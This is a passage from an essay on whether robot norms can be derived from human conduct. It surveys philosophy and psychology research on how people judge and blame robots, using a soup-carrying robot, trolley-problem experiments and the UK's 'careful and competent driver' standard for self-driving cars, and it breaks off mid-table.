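The word "competent" can hide this gap. If it means carrying soup as one should, the first premise already contains a moral judgement by whoever chose which people to observe. If it only means skilful, some of the people observed may be reckless.

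The fact that people demand a behaviour of one another does not show that robots should adopt it. Such a demand, called an injunctive norm, is a fact about a community, and communities have demanded terrible things. Human conduct is still useful evidence. People who have carried hot soup for years know a lot about what causes burns, and a custom may reflect reasons that nobody wrote down. But an engineer who relies on this evidence assumes that these people wanted to avoid burns and mostly knew how.

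### Opposite goals, same behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how much depends on such assumptions. The paper discusses inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer observes a person's behaviour and infers a *reward function*, a score for how much the person values each action in each situation. This would be fairly easy if people always chose what they valued most, but they make systematic mistakes. The computer must therefore also infer the *planner*, the person's way of getting from goals to actions, and it can observe only the behaviour that the reward function and planner produce together.

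Suppose that a waiter can either wait for a child or walk on, and always waits. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Value of waiting | Value of walking on | Planner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 0 | Choose the higher value | Wait |
| Malicious but perverse | −1 | 0 | Choose the lower value | Wait |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Wait, whatever the values | Wait |

The malicious waiter would rather walk on but always does the opposite of what would serve her goals. Reversing both the goals and the way of choosing leaves the behaviour unchanged. Further observation cannot rule out this explanation, because the proof assumes that the computer already knows what the person would do in every situation. For any reward function, some way of choosing would produce the same behaviour.

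Preferring the simplest explanation would probably not help the computer choose the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that would output the explanation. Turning the careful waiter into the malicious one takes little more than two minus signs, so the two programs are about equally long. An accurate account of a real person is probably longer than some of the absurd ones, since it must specify the strength of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this difference in length but do not prove it, and their results also depend on choosing a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has managed to define.

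A robot that only imitated the waiter would wait whichever of the three explanations was correct. Which one is correct matters when a robot has to improve on human behaviour or deal with something new. If the adults who hurry past children while carrying hot pans knowingly accept the risk, a robot that served their goals would hurry too, but if they underestimate the risk, the robot would serve them better by waiting. We couldn't tell which is true from film of their kitchens, however much we had, without an assumption about how they choose.

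People nevertheless judge one another's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. One might be that someone who cries out after a spill did not want to spill anything. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, would be enough to infer people's goals.

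They describe their result as an instance of Hume's problem, but "parallel" seems more accurate. Their "ought" is what a person wants, which is itself a fact about that person. Even if a computer worked out exactly what the hurrying adults wanted, that would not show whether they were right to want it. Deriving a norm from behaviour therefore takes one assumption to get from behaviour to goals and another to get from goals to what is right.

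### Reasons that depend on the person acting

Even when an engineer knows why people are right to do something, the reason may not apply to a robot. Some norms exist because of human limits. A waiter should not carry four bowls at once if he would drop one, but a robot with four steady arms could. Robots also lack abilities that people rely on. A cook may safely walk past a toddler at her usual pace because she would feel the child brush against her leg. The same pace would be unsafe for a robot without touch sensors.

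Self-preservation is another reason that often doesn't transfer from humans to robots. In *Feats without Heroes*, Scheutz and Arnold (2016) imagine a robot repairing a road when a child runs after a ball into the path of a car that cannot stop in time. People would call a human worker a hero for stepping in, partly because she would be risking her life and her family may depend on her. Moral philosophers call such acts *supererogatory*, meaning they go beyond what anyone can demand. The robot has no family and presumably does not suffer, so it lacks the usual excuse for not stepping in. Scheutz and Arnold suggest that what would be heroic for a person may just be the best action for a robot, which might even detach one of its limbs to use as a tool. Similarly, a person who feels a pan of soup slipping may jump back to protect their feet, but a robot should let the soup pour over itself.

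However, fear also keeps people from acting rashly. Someone who glimpses movement near a road will seldom leap in front of a car, but a fearless robot might do so at every false alarm and injure the people in the car. A norm of self-sacrifice would therefore need to state how sure the robot must be that someone needs saving and how much danger it may create for others.

Scheutz and Arnold suggest adapting the legal test of what a reasonable person would have done by imagining a person with the robot's abilities who faced the same risks. This is more useful than having robots imitate people because it adjusts the standard to fit the machine. They also point out that people could endanger themselves by imitating robots. If a robot jumps onto a railway track to rescue a fallen passenger and survives contact with the braking train, it may have to discourage bystanders from copying it.

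Norms of personal loyalty are harder to apply to robots. If soup spills near two children, few people would blame a father for pulling his own child away first. A robot has no child, but its owner may want it to put the family's children before visitors. It is unclear whether an owner can transfer this kind of permission to a machine. The father's permission seems to come from his relationship with his child, and a guest could reasonably object to a product that ranked the children in the room.

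Finally, some norms protect the rights of the person who acts. An employee may take a break or refuse to work at night. Scheutz and Arnold describe a severely depressed owner who asks a home robot to sit by the bed all night, although its battery will be damaged if it does not recharge. A human carer could insist on sleeping. The robot has no claim to rest, so the damage matters only because it might leave the robot unable to help later. If the owner is in danger that night, the robot should probably stay.

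Many of these derivations work better if they start from an outcome. Scheutz and Arnold propose a format for norms in which a context makes an action or a state of affairs obligatory or permissible. In one of their cases, a care home resident in agony asks for a painkiller a few hours early. The absent doctor has said that an early dose would do no harm, but has not authorised one. The robot is obliged to bring about a state, the patient's relief, but forbidden to take one action that would achieve it. It can therefore look for other means, such as comforting the patient, or weigh one norm against the other. In the soup example, the outcome that should transfer is that no child gets burned. A person achieves this by waiting, but a robot could also close a locking lid.

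### One policy in thousands of kitchens

A robot's maker also makes a different kind of choice from a cook. Suppose a careful cook has a one in 100,000 chance of burning someone each time she carries soup. If 50,000 robots with the same risk each carry soup twice a day, they will burn one person a day on average. Equally careful cooks doing the same work would burn just as many people, so copying a human standard does not by itself increase the number of injuries.

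A single decision by the maker affects far more people than one by the cook, who decides only for her own kitchen. The maker decides for 36.5 million servings a year, and one change to the software could prevent hundreds of burns. Nobody expects the cook to study burn statistics, but a maker who took only as much care as she does might be negligent. The robots' mistakes are also likely to coincide. Cooks make different mistakes on different days, but a faulty monthly update could make every robot misjudge its distance from small children on the same evening. The maker therefore has good reason to test each update in a few homes first, though a cook who decides to walk faster has no need for such a trial.

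Some norms for robots have no human counterpart. A robot should disclose that it is a machine if a guest could mistake it for a person, for instance when hearing its voice from another room. Waiters do not announce that they are human, so their conduct provides no model for this. The robot should also tell guests when a remote operator is looking through its camera.

A defender of the derivation could appeal to a more general human norm. A medical student tells patients that she is not yet a doctor, because people should not let others rely on a false belief about who is treating them. That reason also applies to robots. But the disclosure norm then comes from applying a moral principle to a new case, not from observing waiters.

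### Norm competence

An engineer who knows which norms a robot should follow still has to implement them. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to perform or avoid an action in a certain context, provided that enough members of the community follow the instruction and demand that others follow it. Queuing for coffee is a norm, but putting milk in it is only a widespread preference, because people do not demand it of one another. An agent complies with a norm only if it acts as it does because it knows that people follow and demand the behaviour. A robot whose motor cannot run fast while it holds a pan would therefore not be complying with a norm when it moves slowly, although it might be just as safe as a robot that was.

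Malle and his co-authors derive several requirements from the way people handle norms:

- *Types.* The robot must distinguish prescriptions, which give it goals, from prohibitions, which make it abandon a goal, and from permissions, which let it continue.
- *Context.* It must recognise where it is, who is present and in what role. When the researchers asked people which norms applied in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95 per cent of the norms they mentioned belonged to only one scene.
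- *Prevalence.* It needs an estimate of how many people follow each norm. The designer has to supply a starting value, which the robot can correct by watching people and asking them.
- *Strength of demand.* People distinguish what is "suggested" from what is "required". One proposal uses a scale on which 0 means prohibited, 0.5 optional and 1 prescribed, with a margin of uncertainty that reflects prevalence.
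- *Conflicts.* When every available action violates some norm, the robot should keep the total cost of its violations as low as possible, counting stronger norms more heavily.
- *Organisation.* Norms that apply together should be linked, so that the robot does not have to compare every possible action with every norm it knows.

Suppose that "do what the owner asks" has a value of 0.8 in the robot's network and "keep hot pans away from children" has 0.98. The order to hurry makes the two norms conflict, and the robot should violate the weaker one. Because it represents both norms, it can also explain the delay to its owner. Malle and colleagues consider this a major advantage over systems that learn only which action is best and so cannot detect a conflict between norms.

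People learn norms from explicit instructions, from what others do, from how their actions help or hurt them, and from approval and disapproval. Each source has gaps. A robot usually can't learn a prohibition by watching people who all obey it, because it never sees the prohibited act. Common behavior also doesn't always reflect a norm. On a hot day at the beach, many people queue for ice cream and many eat it, but only the queuing follows a norm. One clue is that people queue even though they would rather be served at once. A robot in a classroom might not realize that some of the pupils' rules don't apply to the teacher, and conclude that the teacher keeps breaking them. Disapproval is informative, but it is rarest in well-behaved communities, where designers would most like a robot to learn. Learning by trial and error is also unacceptable when an error could cause serious harm, such as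 scalding a child.

Malle and his co-authors therefore recommend a hybrid approach. Designers install a starting set of legal, moral and social norms, which the robot updates by observing, receiving instruction and asking for advice. The starting set could be a robot constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language. In 2019 they thought artificial agents could not recognise the relations that define a context. Large AI models have probably reduced that obstacle, and they also learn from text that spells out prohibitions observers would never see in people's behaviour. But a robot still cannot tell from watching a crowd whether everyone is obeying a rule or doing what they like.

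Norm competence does not close Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", because both parts of the definition, what people do and what they demand, are facts about a community. If a household expected servants to put the host's impatience first, a perfectly norm-competent robot would learn to hurry, whether or not it should. Malle and his co-authors write that science would have to identify the norms for the starting set. Researchers can find out which norms a community has, but which of them a robot ought to follow is a moral choice.

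### Paraethics and the norms of human roles

Torrance avoids part of this problem by modelling his paraethics, the quasi-moral expectations he wants for robots, on "morally-acceptable human behaviour". Calling behaviour acceptable involves judging it, so he does not try to derive norms from conduct alone. He also thinks people may treat a robot that feels nothing as having duties if they put it in charge of decisions that would matter morally if a human made them. This gives him a reason to accept the third premise without assuming that the robot has a mind.

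Torrance expects each field, such as policing, medical care, home care and education, to need its own precepts, including some about how robots treat themselves. Acceptable human behaviour seems a sensible starting point for these, but it is sometimes too lenient. For example, it may not be acceptable to build a robot that stays on the pavement while a car approaches a child, although it is acceptable for a frightened worker to do so.

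*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2025) examines in more detail which norms carry over when an AI system takes on a human role. For example, a maths tutoring chatbot behaves properly if it refuses to talk about a user's loneliness, but a chatbot in a mental health app does not. The paper distinguishes four functions of relationships (care, transaction, hierarchy and mating) and assumes that AI systems are not conscious, at least for the foreseeable future. It mainly discusses conversational AI, but home robots also take on human roles.

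*Hierarchy* is the most relevant function in the soup case. A good human subordinate carries out reasonable instructions promptly and refuses unethical ones. An AI system can easily follow instructions, but refusing an order normally takes independent moral judgement and a willingness to answer for the refusal, which Earp and colleagues think AI systems lack. They argue that designers can and morally should build in limits on obedience anyway, although users can often get around such limits and designers can change them. The norm for a human waiter, with its exception for dangerous orders, therefore applies to the robot too, but people remain responsible for applying the exception well. Earp and colleagues also suggest letting competent users authorise an AI in advance to override them, as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast. For example, an owner could, while calm, tell the robot to ignore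 "hurry" whenever children are in the room.

Robots can reproduce the helpful behaviour involved in *care*, but not the motive. A friend helps out of concern for the other person, while an AI companion may stop helping when a subscription ends. But it does not get tired, so people can expect more patience from it than they could fairly expect from a nurse. Earp et al. worry that people may then start to expect the same patience from nurses.

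Norms of *transaction*, such as returning a favour, mostly do not apply to robots. A robot without welfare cannot benefit from a returned favour, so guests owe it nothing for bringing them soup. If its behaviour suggested that they owed it something, they might repay it with personal data or money that went to its maker. Norms of *mating* assume shared desire and attachment, which a machine can only simulate.

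Relationships with AI systems also usually involve a third party, the provider. The provider is like a parent who hires a nanny, except that the parent cares about the child for the child's own sake, while the provider may not care about the user in this way. The provider can also change the relationship at will. Some users of the AI companion Replika were distressed when it stopped responding to sexual advances after an update. People rarely change character overnight, so human relationships offer little guidance on how much warning users should get before such a change.

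Earp and his co-authors add that the norms of a role differ between cultures. Neighbours in a Chinese farming village may look after one another without keeping track of favours, while neighbours in a city block of flats may owe each other very little. A company that sells the same robot in both places cannot simply base its norms on what neighbours do.

### The argument under each classification

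If robots are tools, the conclusion is a product standard for the maker, so the third premise does not require the robot to have or understand a reason. The premise requires only that soup burns children and that the maker can prevent it. Reasons based on the actor's fear, loyalty or rights no longer apply, unless the fear, loyalty or rights are those of a person affected by the robot's behaviour. The number of robots sold is directly relevant because the maker's decision covers them all.

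If the robot is an extension of its owner, its conduct should be compared with what the owner should do if they were carrying the pan. Some reasons that concern the actor might then apply to the robot after all. A robot might exercise its owner's right to decide who enters the house, as a lawyer can exercise a client's rights. But the owner could not use the robot to escape a duty to the child. The owner's fear of getting burned also could not excuse the robot for dodging the soup, since the owner is in no danger.

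If the robot is an agent in its own right, the answer depends on the test for agency. Floridi and Sanders could apply the norm to the robot itself, while Himma would apply it to the makers of any robot that lacked consciousness. A future robot that could suffer would have interests. Some reasons for human norms that don't apply to today's robots would then apply to it, and people could no longer assume that it should pour the soup over itself.

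## How people classify and judge robots

Philosophers need a theory of agency to decide whether a norm applies to a robot or only to its maker. Guests served hot soup by a robot have no such theory, but they still classify it in some way, and they will blame somebody if it burns a child. Psychologists have studied how people classify robots and whether they judge them by the same norms they apply to humans.

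### Agency and experience

In 2007 the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner published a survey in which people assessed the minds of 13 characters, including a baby, a robot and God. The answers varied along two dimensions, *agency* (the perceived capacity to plan and act) and *experience* (the perceived capacity to sense and feel). *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reports that respondents placed the robot's agency between that of a young chimpanzee and that of a five-year-old child, but rated its experience about the same as a dead person's.

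Ladak and colleagues ran a similar survey with real products. Their 975 participants matched the US population by age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant saw a picture and a two-sentence description of each of 13 entities, drawn at random from 14 AI systems and 12 other things. They rated each entity from 0 to 100 on agency, experience, moral agency and moral patiency.

| Rating | Lowest of all 26 | Lowest AI | Highest AI | Adult human |
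|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 4 (rock) | 22 (Jennie, a robot puppy) | 39 (Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy) | 94 |
| Experience | 4 (plate) | 5 (Roomba) | 17 (Jennie) | 97 |
| Moral agency | 9 (plate) | 23 (Roomba) | 55 (Tesla Full Self-Driving car) | 94 |
| Moral patiency | 12 (rock) | 18 (Roomba) | 36 (Jennie) | 95 |

Participants thought that even the robot puppy felt far less than an ant. They gave the Tesla about as much moral agency as a chimpanzee, though less than a corporation. These answers seem closer to the view of Floridi and Sanders, who call unfeeling machines moral agents, than to that of Himma, who requires consciousness. But among the AI systems, perceived experience, including the capacity to feel, predicted the moral agency they attributed about as well as perceived agency did.

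The Tesla's score may partly reflect how the survey measured moral agency. Participants rated how morally wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person, and how far it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a negative outcome. They could answer the first question by judging how bad the harm would be, and a car can kill a pedestrian, while a Roomba can hardly hurt anyone. Even a dinner plate scored 9, which suggests that some people were not rating moral agency in the philosophers' sense.

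### A new category between person and thing

The psychologist Peter Kahn and his colleagues introduced 90 children, aged 9, 12 and 15, to a humanoid robot called Robovie, which a hidden operator controlled. After about 15 minutes, an experimenter interrupted a game and put Robovie in a closet. Robovie objected that this was unfair and said it was afraid of the dark. In interviews afterwards, most of the children said that Robovie had feelings, could be their friend and deserved fair treatment. Most also thought that people could buy and sell it and that it should not be allowed to vote.

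The 15-year-olds credited Robovie with less than the younger children did. Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom found a similar trend in studies of 415 children and 156 adults (*Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*). Children generally attributed moral standing and a mental life to a humanoid robot, but older children were less inclined to think that it had feelings, and adults overwhelmingly denied that it did.

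In another of Kahn's experiments, Robovie judged a scavenger hunt and wrongly told each of 40 students that they had not found enough objects to win a $20 prize. About two thirds held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. They blamed it less than they would a person but more than they would a vending machine.

Kahn proposes that people see social robots as a new category of being. The question of whether an orange object is red or yellow has no good answer, because orange is a colour of its own. Likewise, he thinks, people who hesitate over whether a robot is alive may have started to form a third category, rather than being confused about the two old ones.

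The children's answers about Robovie's moral standing give this proposal only moderate support. The combination is not new, because a dog can also be a friend and suffer unfair treatment, yet people buy and sell dogs and don't let them vote. The stronger evidence is that some children would not classify Robovie as either living or non-living, whereas nobody hesitates to call a dog living. But a child who gives a mixed answer to an unfamiliar question may just be unsure.

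### Robots as depictions of agents

In a 2023 article, the psychologist Herbert Clark and the linguist Kerstin Fischer explain the same behaviour without a new category. They argue that people treat social robots as *depictions* of agents, as they treat puppets and ventriloquists' dummies. A person watching a puppet show keeps track of the cloth and wood, the figure they form, and the character it represents. A guest could likewise see the soup carrier as a machine on wheels, a likeness of a waiter, and a polite character who says "Excuse me". She can thank the character and then look for the machine's off switch without contradicting herself.

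The account also covers blame. People know that a ventriloquist is responsible for what the dummy says, and Clark and Fischer think that people likewise recognise human authorities behind a robot. If so, ordinary people's thinking is close to the tool view or the surrogate model, even when they chat with the robot.

Most of the students in Kahn's scavenger hunt blamed Robovie itself, which is a problem for Clark and Fischer's depiction account. They could reply that the students were blaming the character, as filmgoers hate a villain without wanting the actor punished. But the students had apparently lost a real 20 dollars, which makes it less plausible that they were only playing along. Researchers could test the two explanations by asking who should pay the students back. If everyone who blamed Robovie named the people who ran the game, that would support the depiction account.

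Seibt, who denies that such interactions are make-believe, would reject the account. Small children may also not understand that a robot is a depiction, which would fit the finding that they attribute less to robots as they get older. The account seems most plausible for adults interacting with a machine that has a face and a script. It explains less well why people sometimes blame industrial arms, which depict nobody.

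### One miner or four

A second line of research began with *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015), which reports two online experiments with 316 participants in total. The experiments used a version of the trolley problem, a standard puzzle in moral philosophy. A train without brakes is about to crash and kill four miners. A repairman, or in the other version a "state-of-the-art" repair robot, can switch the train to a side rail, where it will kill one miner.

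Participants expected the robot, more than the human, to sacrifice the one miner, and they blamed the robot more than the human for not doing so. They generally thought the human was permitted to switch the train, but blamed him more for switching it than for doing nothing.

These results are separate because people can judge what is permissible before anything happens, whereas blame also depends on what the agent knew, intended and had reason to do. The result about blame has held up better. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, reanalysed data from the first experiment and found that 73.5 per cent of participants would permit the robot to switch the train and 65.4 per cent would permit the human. With only 127 people, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. In later replications by Scheutz and Malle, the norms for humans and robots were indistinguishable.

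In a series of studies with more than 3,000 Americans, the difference in blame persisted but was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

### Changing the robot's appearance

A participant who reads "repair robot" might imagine a metal box or something like a person, so Malle and Scheutz added drawings in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016). In their first experiment, 633 participants read about a human, a mechanical-looking robot, a humanoid robot or an AI built into the mine. The two robots were described identically. Participants blamed the human more for switching the train than for leaving it alone, but blamed the mechanical robot more for leaving it alone. They judged the humanoid robot and the AI much as they judged the human.

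The difference between the human and the mechanical robot disappeared when the text described the choice as directing the train "toward the single miner". It also did not appear in a second experiment with 941 participants, and the researchers could not explain why. A third experiment, with 423 participants, used a new scenario in which the agent can stop the train by opening a chute that drops a heavy cart onto the tracks. Judgments of the mechanical robot again followed the earlier pattern, though the result for the illustrated version fell just short of statistical significance.

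Malle and Scheutz conclude, with reservations, that a robot's appearance changes moral judgement, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. In the first experiment, moral judgements of the mechanical robot differed significantly from those of the human, and judgements of the humanoid robot did not. This does not show that judgements of the two robots differed, and when the researchers compared them directly, the difference was not significant.

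### Japan and the United States

Komatsu and colleagues expected culture to affect norms more than blame. They reasoned that norms express a community's traditions, while blame relies on ways of explaining behaviour that people in most cultures share. Their first experiment used the original scenario with 503 participants in Japan, and their second used the chute scenario with 712 participants in Japan and 422 in the United States.

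In the second experiment, 50.6 per cent of the Japanese participants would permit the robot to open the chute, while 39.7 per cent would permit the human to do so. The Americans made no such distinction (54.8 per cent for the robot and 56.8 per cent for the human). In both countries, participants blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing. This difference in blame was not significant among the Americans alone, but their sample was smaller, and the difference did not vary reliably between the two countries.

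The table gives average blame on a slider from no blame to the most blame possible. "Acts" means the agent sacrifices one miner to save four.

| Experiment | Human acts | Human does nothing | Robot acts | Robot does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and Scheutz, first experiment, mechanical robot, neutral wording | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Malle and Scheutz, third experiment, no pictures | 53.0 | 22.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
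| Malle and Scheutz, third experiment, mechanical robot | 49.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 38.7 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, Japan | 38.3 | 22.0 | 36.3 | 30.4 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, both countries | 41.2 | 14.3 | 42.4 | 23.7 |

In the 2021 experiments, participants blamed both the robot and the human more for sacrificing the miner than for doing nothing. The only difference was that they were less lenient towards a robot that did nothing than towards a human who did the same. An engineer who had heard that people want robots to sacrifice one for the many, and programmed a robot to do so, would have attracted more blame in both experiments.

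The 2016 figures look different partly because they include people who refused to blame a robot at all. Between 23 and 35 per cent of participants in those experiments rejected the artificial agents as targets of blame, often by setting the slider to zero, which lowers every average for the robot. Komatsu and colleagues excluded such participants, so their blame results describe only people who are willing to blame a robot. In their second experiment, 23.8 per cent of the Americans in the robot condition and 16.7 per cent of the Japanese rejected the robot as a target when explaining their blame ratings, typically saying that a robot has no moral compass or only follows its program.

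### Blame for ordinary accidents

Few robots will ever have to choose between one miner and four. *Hazardous machinery* (Dawtry and Callan, 2024) studied accidents more like the spilled soup. In one of its 24 scenarios, a worker at a car plant is repairing a conveyor belt when a metal rod pierces his shoulder. Some participants read that an "autonomous fabrication robot" was moving the rod, and others read that a "fabrication machine" was. The text was otherwise identical and did not mention any decision by the machine.

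In two experiments, with 145 and 143 participants, the word "robot" raised both perceived agency and blame by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. Perceived feeling stayed close to zero under either label. In the first experiment, participants also judged the manager in charge of safety, whom they blamed about equally in both versions.

The third experiment gave 282 participants a story about an armed robot that fatally wounds a girl during a raid. Participants blamed a more sophisticated robot more (3.5 out of 7) than a less sophisticated one (3.0), but the robot's sophistication made no detectable difference to how much they blamed the commanding officer (5.0) or the operator (about 4.8).

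Fritz and colleagues warn that calling a machine an agent may let responsible people escape blame. In these experiments, describing the machine as more agent-like led people to blame it somewhat more, without noticeably reducing the blame for humans. That is mildly reassuring, though nobody in the stories was trying to use the label as an excuse, and "autonomous robot" is a weaker phrase than "moral agent". The results also suggest that many people find someone or something to blame even where Danaher fears a retribution gap, although blaming a robot may not satisfy a wish to punish.

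Perceived autonomy seems to matter in other settings too. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) describes research by Furlough and colleagues in which participants blamed a non-autonomous robot about as much as they blamed the surroundings, but blamed an autonomous robot almost as much as they blamed its human partner.

In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) looked at cases in which a human and a machine act independently and both contribute to the harm. In three studies, 628 participants read about driving, medicine and military decisions. They blamed an agent that had violated a norm more than one that had not, and it made no difference whether the agent was human or machine. In the third study, blame for one agent reduced blame for the other.

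This last result is less reassuring than Dawtry and Callan's. Perhaps the manager in the car plant kept their share of the blame because safety was their job, whereas people choose between two independent drivers when deciding who caused a crash. If so, the parents of the scalded child might blame the owner less on learning that the robot had ignored a safety rule, but still blame the maker in full, though neither experiment tested this.

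### How wording changes the answer

A scenario has to describe what the robot does, and ordinary action verbs imply mental states. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) reports seven experiments in which a human or a robot did something with good or bad consequences. When the text used mentalistic language, which attributes mental states to the agent, participants held the robot more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones. Without that language, and with a clearer question about responsibility, participants instead gave both humans and robots more praise for good consequences than blame for bad ones, and judged the good consequences more intentional.

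The researchers suggest that people choose a charitable explanation unless the text points to a guilty state of mind. They changed both the question and the description, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed.

The mining scenario uses many words for mental acts. The robot "recognizes" that four people will die and "decides" what to do. In an accident report, an investigator could write that the soup carrier "decided to speed up although it had seen the child", or that its speed rose after its camera registered an object one metre high. Both descriptions might be accurate, but readers of the first would probably blame the robot more.

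### Reconciling the results

The experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. Meier and colleagues studied agents that either violated a norm or did not. In the mine scenario, every choice violates some norm, so people have to decide how much the difficulty of the situation excuses the agent.

Komatsu and colleagues offer an explanation that fits this difference. People can imagine standing at the switch, unable to bring themselves to kill a man, so they forgive a repairman who does nothing. They may not be able to imagine a robot hesitating in this way. On this explanation, people apply the same norm to humans and robots but grant humans an excuse that they do not grant robots. That excuse is weaker when the violation is clear, so humans and robots then receive similar blame.

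The explanation might also account for the effect of appearance, if a human-shaped robot is easier to sympathise with. It predicts that a robot would receive less blame if it gave an understandable reason for hesitating. *Humans, machines, and double standards?* reports that several studies found people want humans and machines to make similar choices in road-accident dilemmas, which also fits the explanation. But the explanation does not show why the Japanese participants were more willing to *permit* the robot's intervention, since they gave that answer before anyone had hesitated. Komatsu and colleagues had predicted that result, reasoning that stable social ties in Japan might make it harder to accept one person sacrificing another, but not a robot doing so. Their own data do not establish that this is the reason.

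### Limits of the evidence

Most of these findings come from people who read a short text and moved a slider. They learned from the text exactly what would happen and what the robot knew, whereas after a real accident both are usually in dispute. Dawtry and Callan point out that most actual injuries by robots have happened in industrial settings, through unsafe working practices, human error or mechanical faults, rather than through a robot's choice between victims. Participants also bear no consequences for the blame they assign, and one who gives a robot 24 points may have no view about whether anyone should repair it, sue its maker or stop buying the product.

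People's judgments about what a robot may do in a story can also be a misleading guide to whether they want robots to make such decisions. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies that suggest people do not want machines to make moral decisions in driving, law, medicine or war, partly because they think machines lack a complete mind. Someone might therefore permit a robot already at the switch to divert the train, but still object to putting it there.

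The samples also limit the conclusions. The 2016 participants were American online workers who received 50 cents each. The second Japanese sample consisted of students with an average age of 21, while the American comparison group consisted of online workers with an average age of 37. Ladak and colleagues had a more representative sample, but from only one country. None of these studies followed the same people over time, so they cannot show how a family would judge its soup-carrying robot after living with it for a year, or after an update changed its behavior.

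The robots in these studies were also mostly imaginary. When Komatsu and colleagues showed participants six pictures and asked which robot they had imagined, the Japanese chose machine-like robots more often than the Americans did. Two people who give the same rating may therefore be judging different machines. Kahn's participants met a real robot, but a person controlled what it said. Their reactions show how people respond to a robot that converses as well as a human, which the robots of that time could not do.

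### What people expect and what robots ought to do

Because of the gap between "is" and "ought", no survey can establish by itself that a robot should sacrifice the miner. People's expectations might still be some evidence if the people who hold them are responding to a good reason. One sign of this would be that an expectation stays the same when irrelevant details change. The judgements about the mine fail this test, since the difference between judgements of humans and robots disappeared when the text mentioned the victim and may have depended on a drawing. Meier and colleagues' finding seems more robust because it held in driving, medicine and war, but it concerns how people assign blame when norms are violated and does not justify the norms.

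Some expectations are plainly unfair. Stedtler and Leventi argue that people often mistake social norms for moral ones. They cite a study in which men liked male robots that refused morally questionable commands but did not like female robots that did the same. A maker who relied on such data might give the soup-carrying robot a woman's voice and make it more obedient. Customers might accept it more readily, but the child would be in more danger.

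People's expectations of a robot matter to its maker even when they are poor evidence of what is right, because people act on them. If guests expect a robot to stop for a child, the maker has to build it to stop or make sure the guests know it will not. Under European product law, a survey could show what safety the guests expected, but a court would still have to decide whether they were *entitled* to expect it.

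## Two methods for turning human standards into robot rules

A maker who knows what guests expect of a soup-carrying robot, and agrees with them, still has to turn those expectations into rules that engineers can follow and test. The British government is doing this for self-driving cars, using a careful and competent human driver as its model. Researchers at Google DeepMind, an AI company, have generated written rules for robots from pictures of things that could go wrong. Neither method depends mainly on watching what people do, though the government's use of a human driver as its model might suggest otherwise.

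### The careful and competent driver

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must prepare a statement of safety principles and use it when deciding whether a vehicle may drive itself on public roads in Great Britain. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that the roads are safer with these vehicles than without them.

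The phrase comes from the law on human driving. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) calls it the legal benchmark for whether a person is driving safely. It is an injunctive norm, and many drivers don't meet it.

Before the act, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, spent about four years reviewing the subject. They consulted on three possible standards, under which a self-driving vehicle would have to:

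1. match a competent and careful driver for safety;
2. match someone who never causes an accident through their own fault; or
3. be safer overall than the average driver.

The average driver is the easiest standard to beat, because the average includes people who drive drunk, exhausted or distracted. Self-driving cars could crash less often than the average driver and still crash more often than careful drivers. Never being at fault in a collision looks like the strictest standard, since even careful drivers occasionally cause one.

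The Department for Transport set out the draft principles in its June consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026). The paper reports that everyone who answered the commissions wanted self-driving vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but that they agreed on little else. The commissions concluded that an acceptable level of safety depends on how much risk the public will accept, and left the choice to ministers. This seems right, because crash statistics can show how often careful drivers hit people but can't determine how often a machine should be allowed to.

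In August 2022 ministers proposed the competent and careful driver as the standard for self-driving vehicles and invited comments. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicles* (2024) reports that 56 per cent of responses were in favour, 39 per cent were against and 5 per cent were neutral, but there were only 66 responses. The question was open-ended, so officials had to judge whether each answer supported the proposal. Support among organisations was 73 per cent, so fewer than half of the individuals can have been in favour.

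Some opponents wanted a higher standard, and others had understood the proposal to be less demanding than the government intended. None thought the standard too strict. The House of Commons Transport Committee's *Self-driving vehicles* records that the committee had called the proposal "too weak and too vague", and that the government rejected its request for a clearer threshold. More detail about what careful driving involves would make the standard less vague, but it could still be too weak for a machine.

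### From people's answers to ten principles

The department issued a call for evidence in summer 2025 to find out what careful and competent driving consists of. A summary of the replies, also titled *Automated vehicles* (Department for Transport, 2026), reports 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. The organisations included eleven safety and road-user groups, nine insurers and seven vehicle or technology companies, but no universities or disability groups.

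Most respondents described behaviour, such as braking smoothly, anticipating hazards, obeying the Highway Code (the official rules for road users), understanding hand signals and driving safely in all conditions. The department also commissioned six workshops with members of the public, who gave similar answers and tended not to mention statistics or outcomes. They often found the phrase "careful and competent" ambiguous, but accepted it more readily once they knew it meant better than average.

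Officials grouped the behaviours into five themes and wrote one or more principles for each. They do not spell out every connection, but most are easy to see:

| Starting point | Draft principles, shortened |
|---|---|
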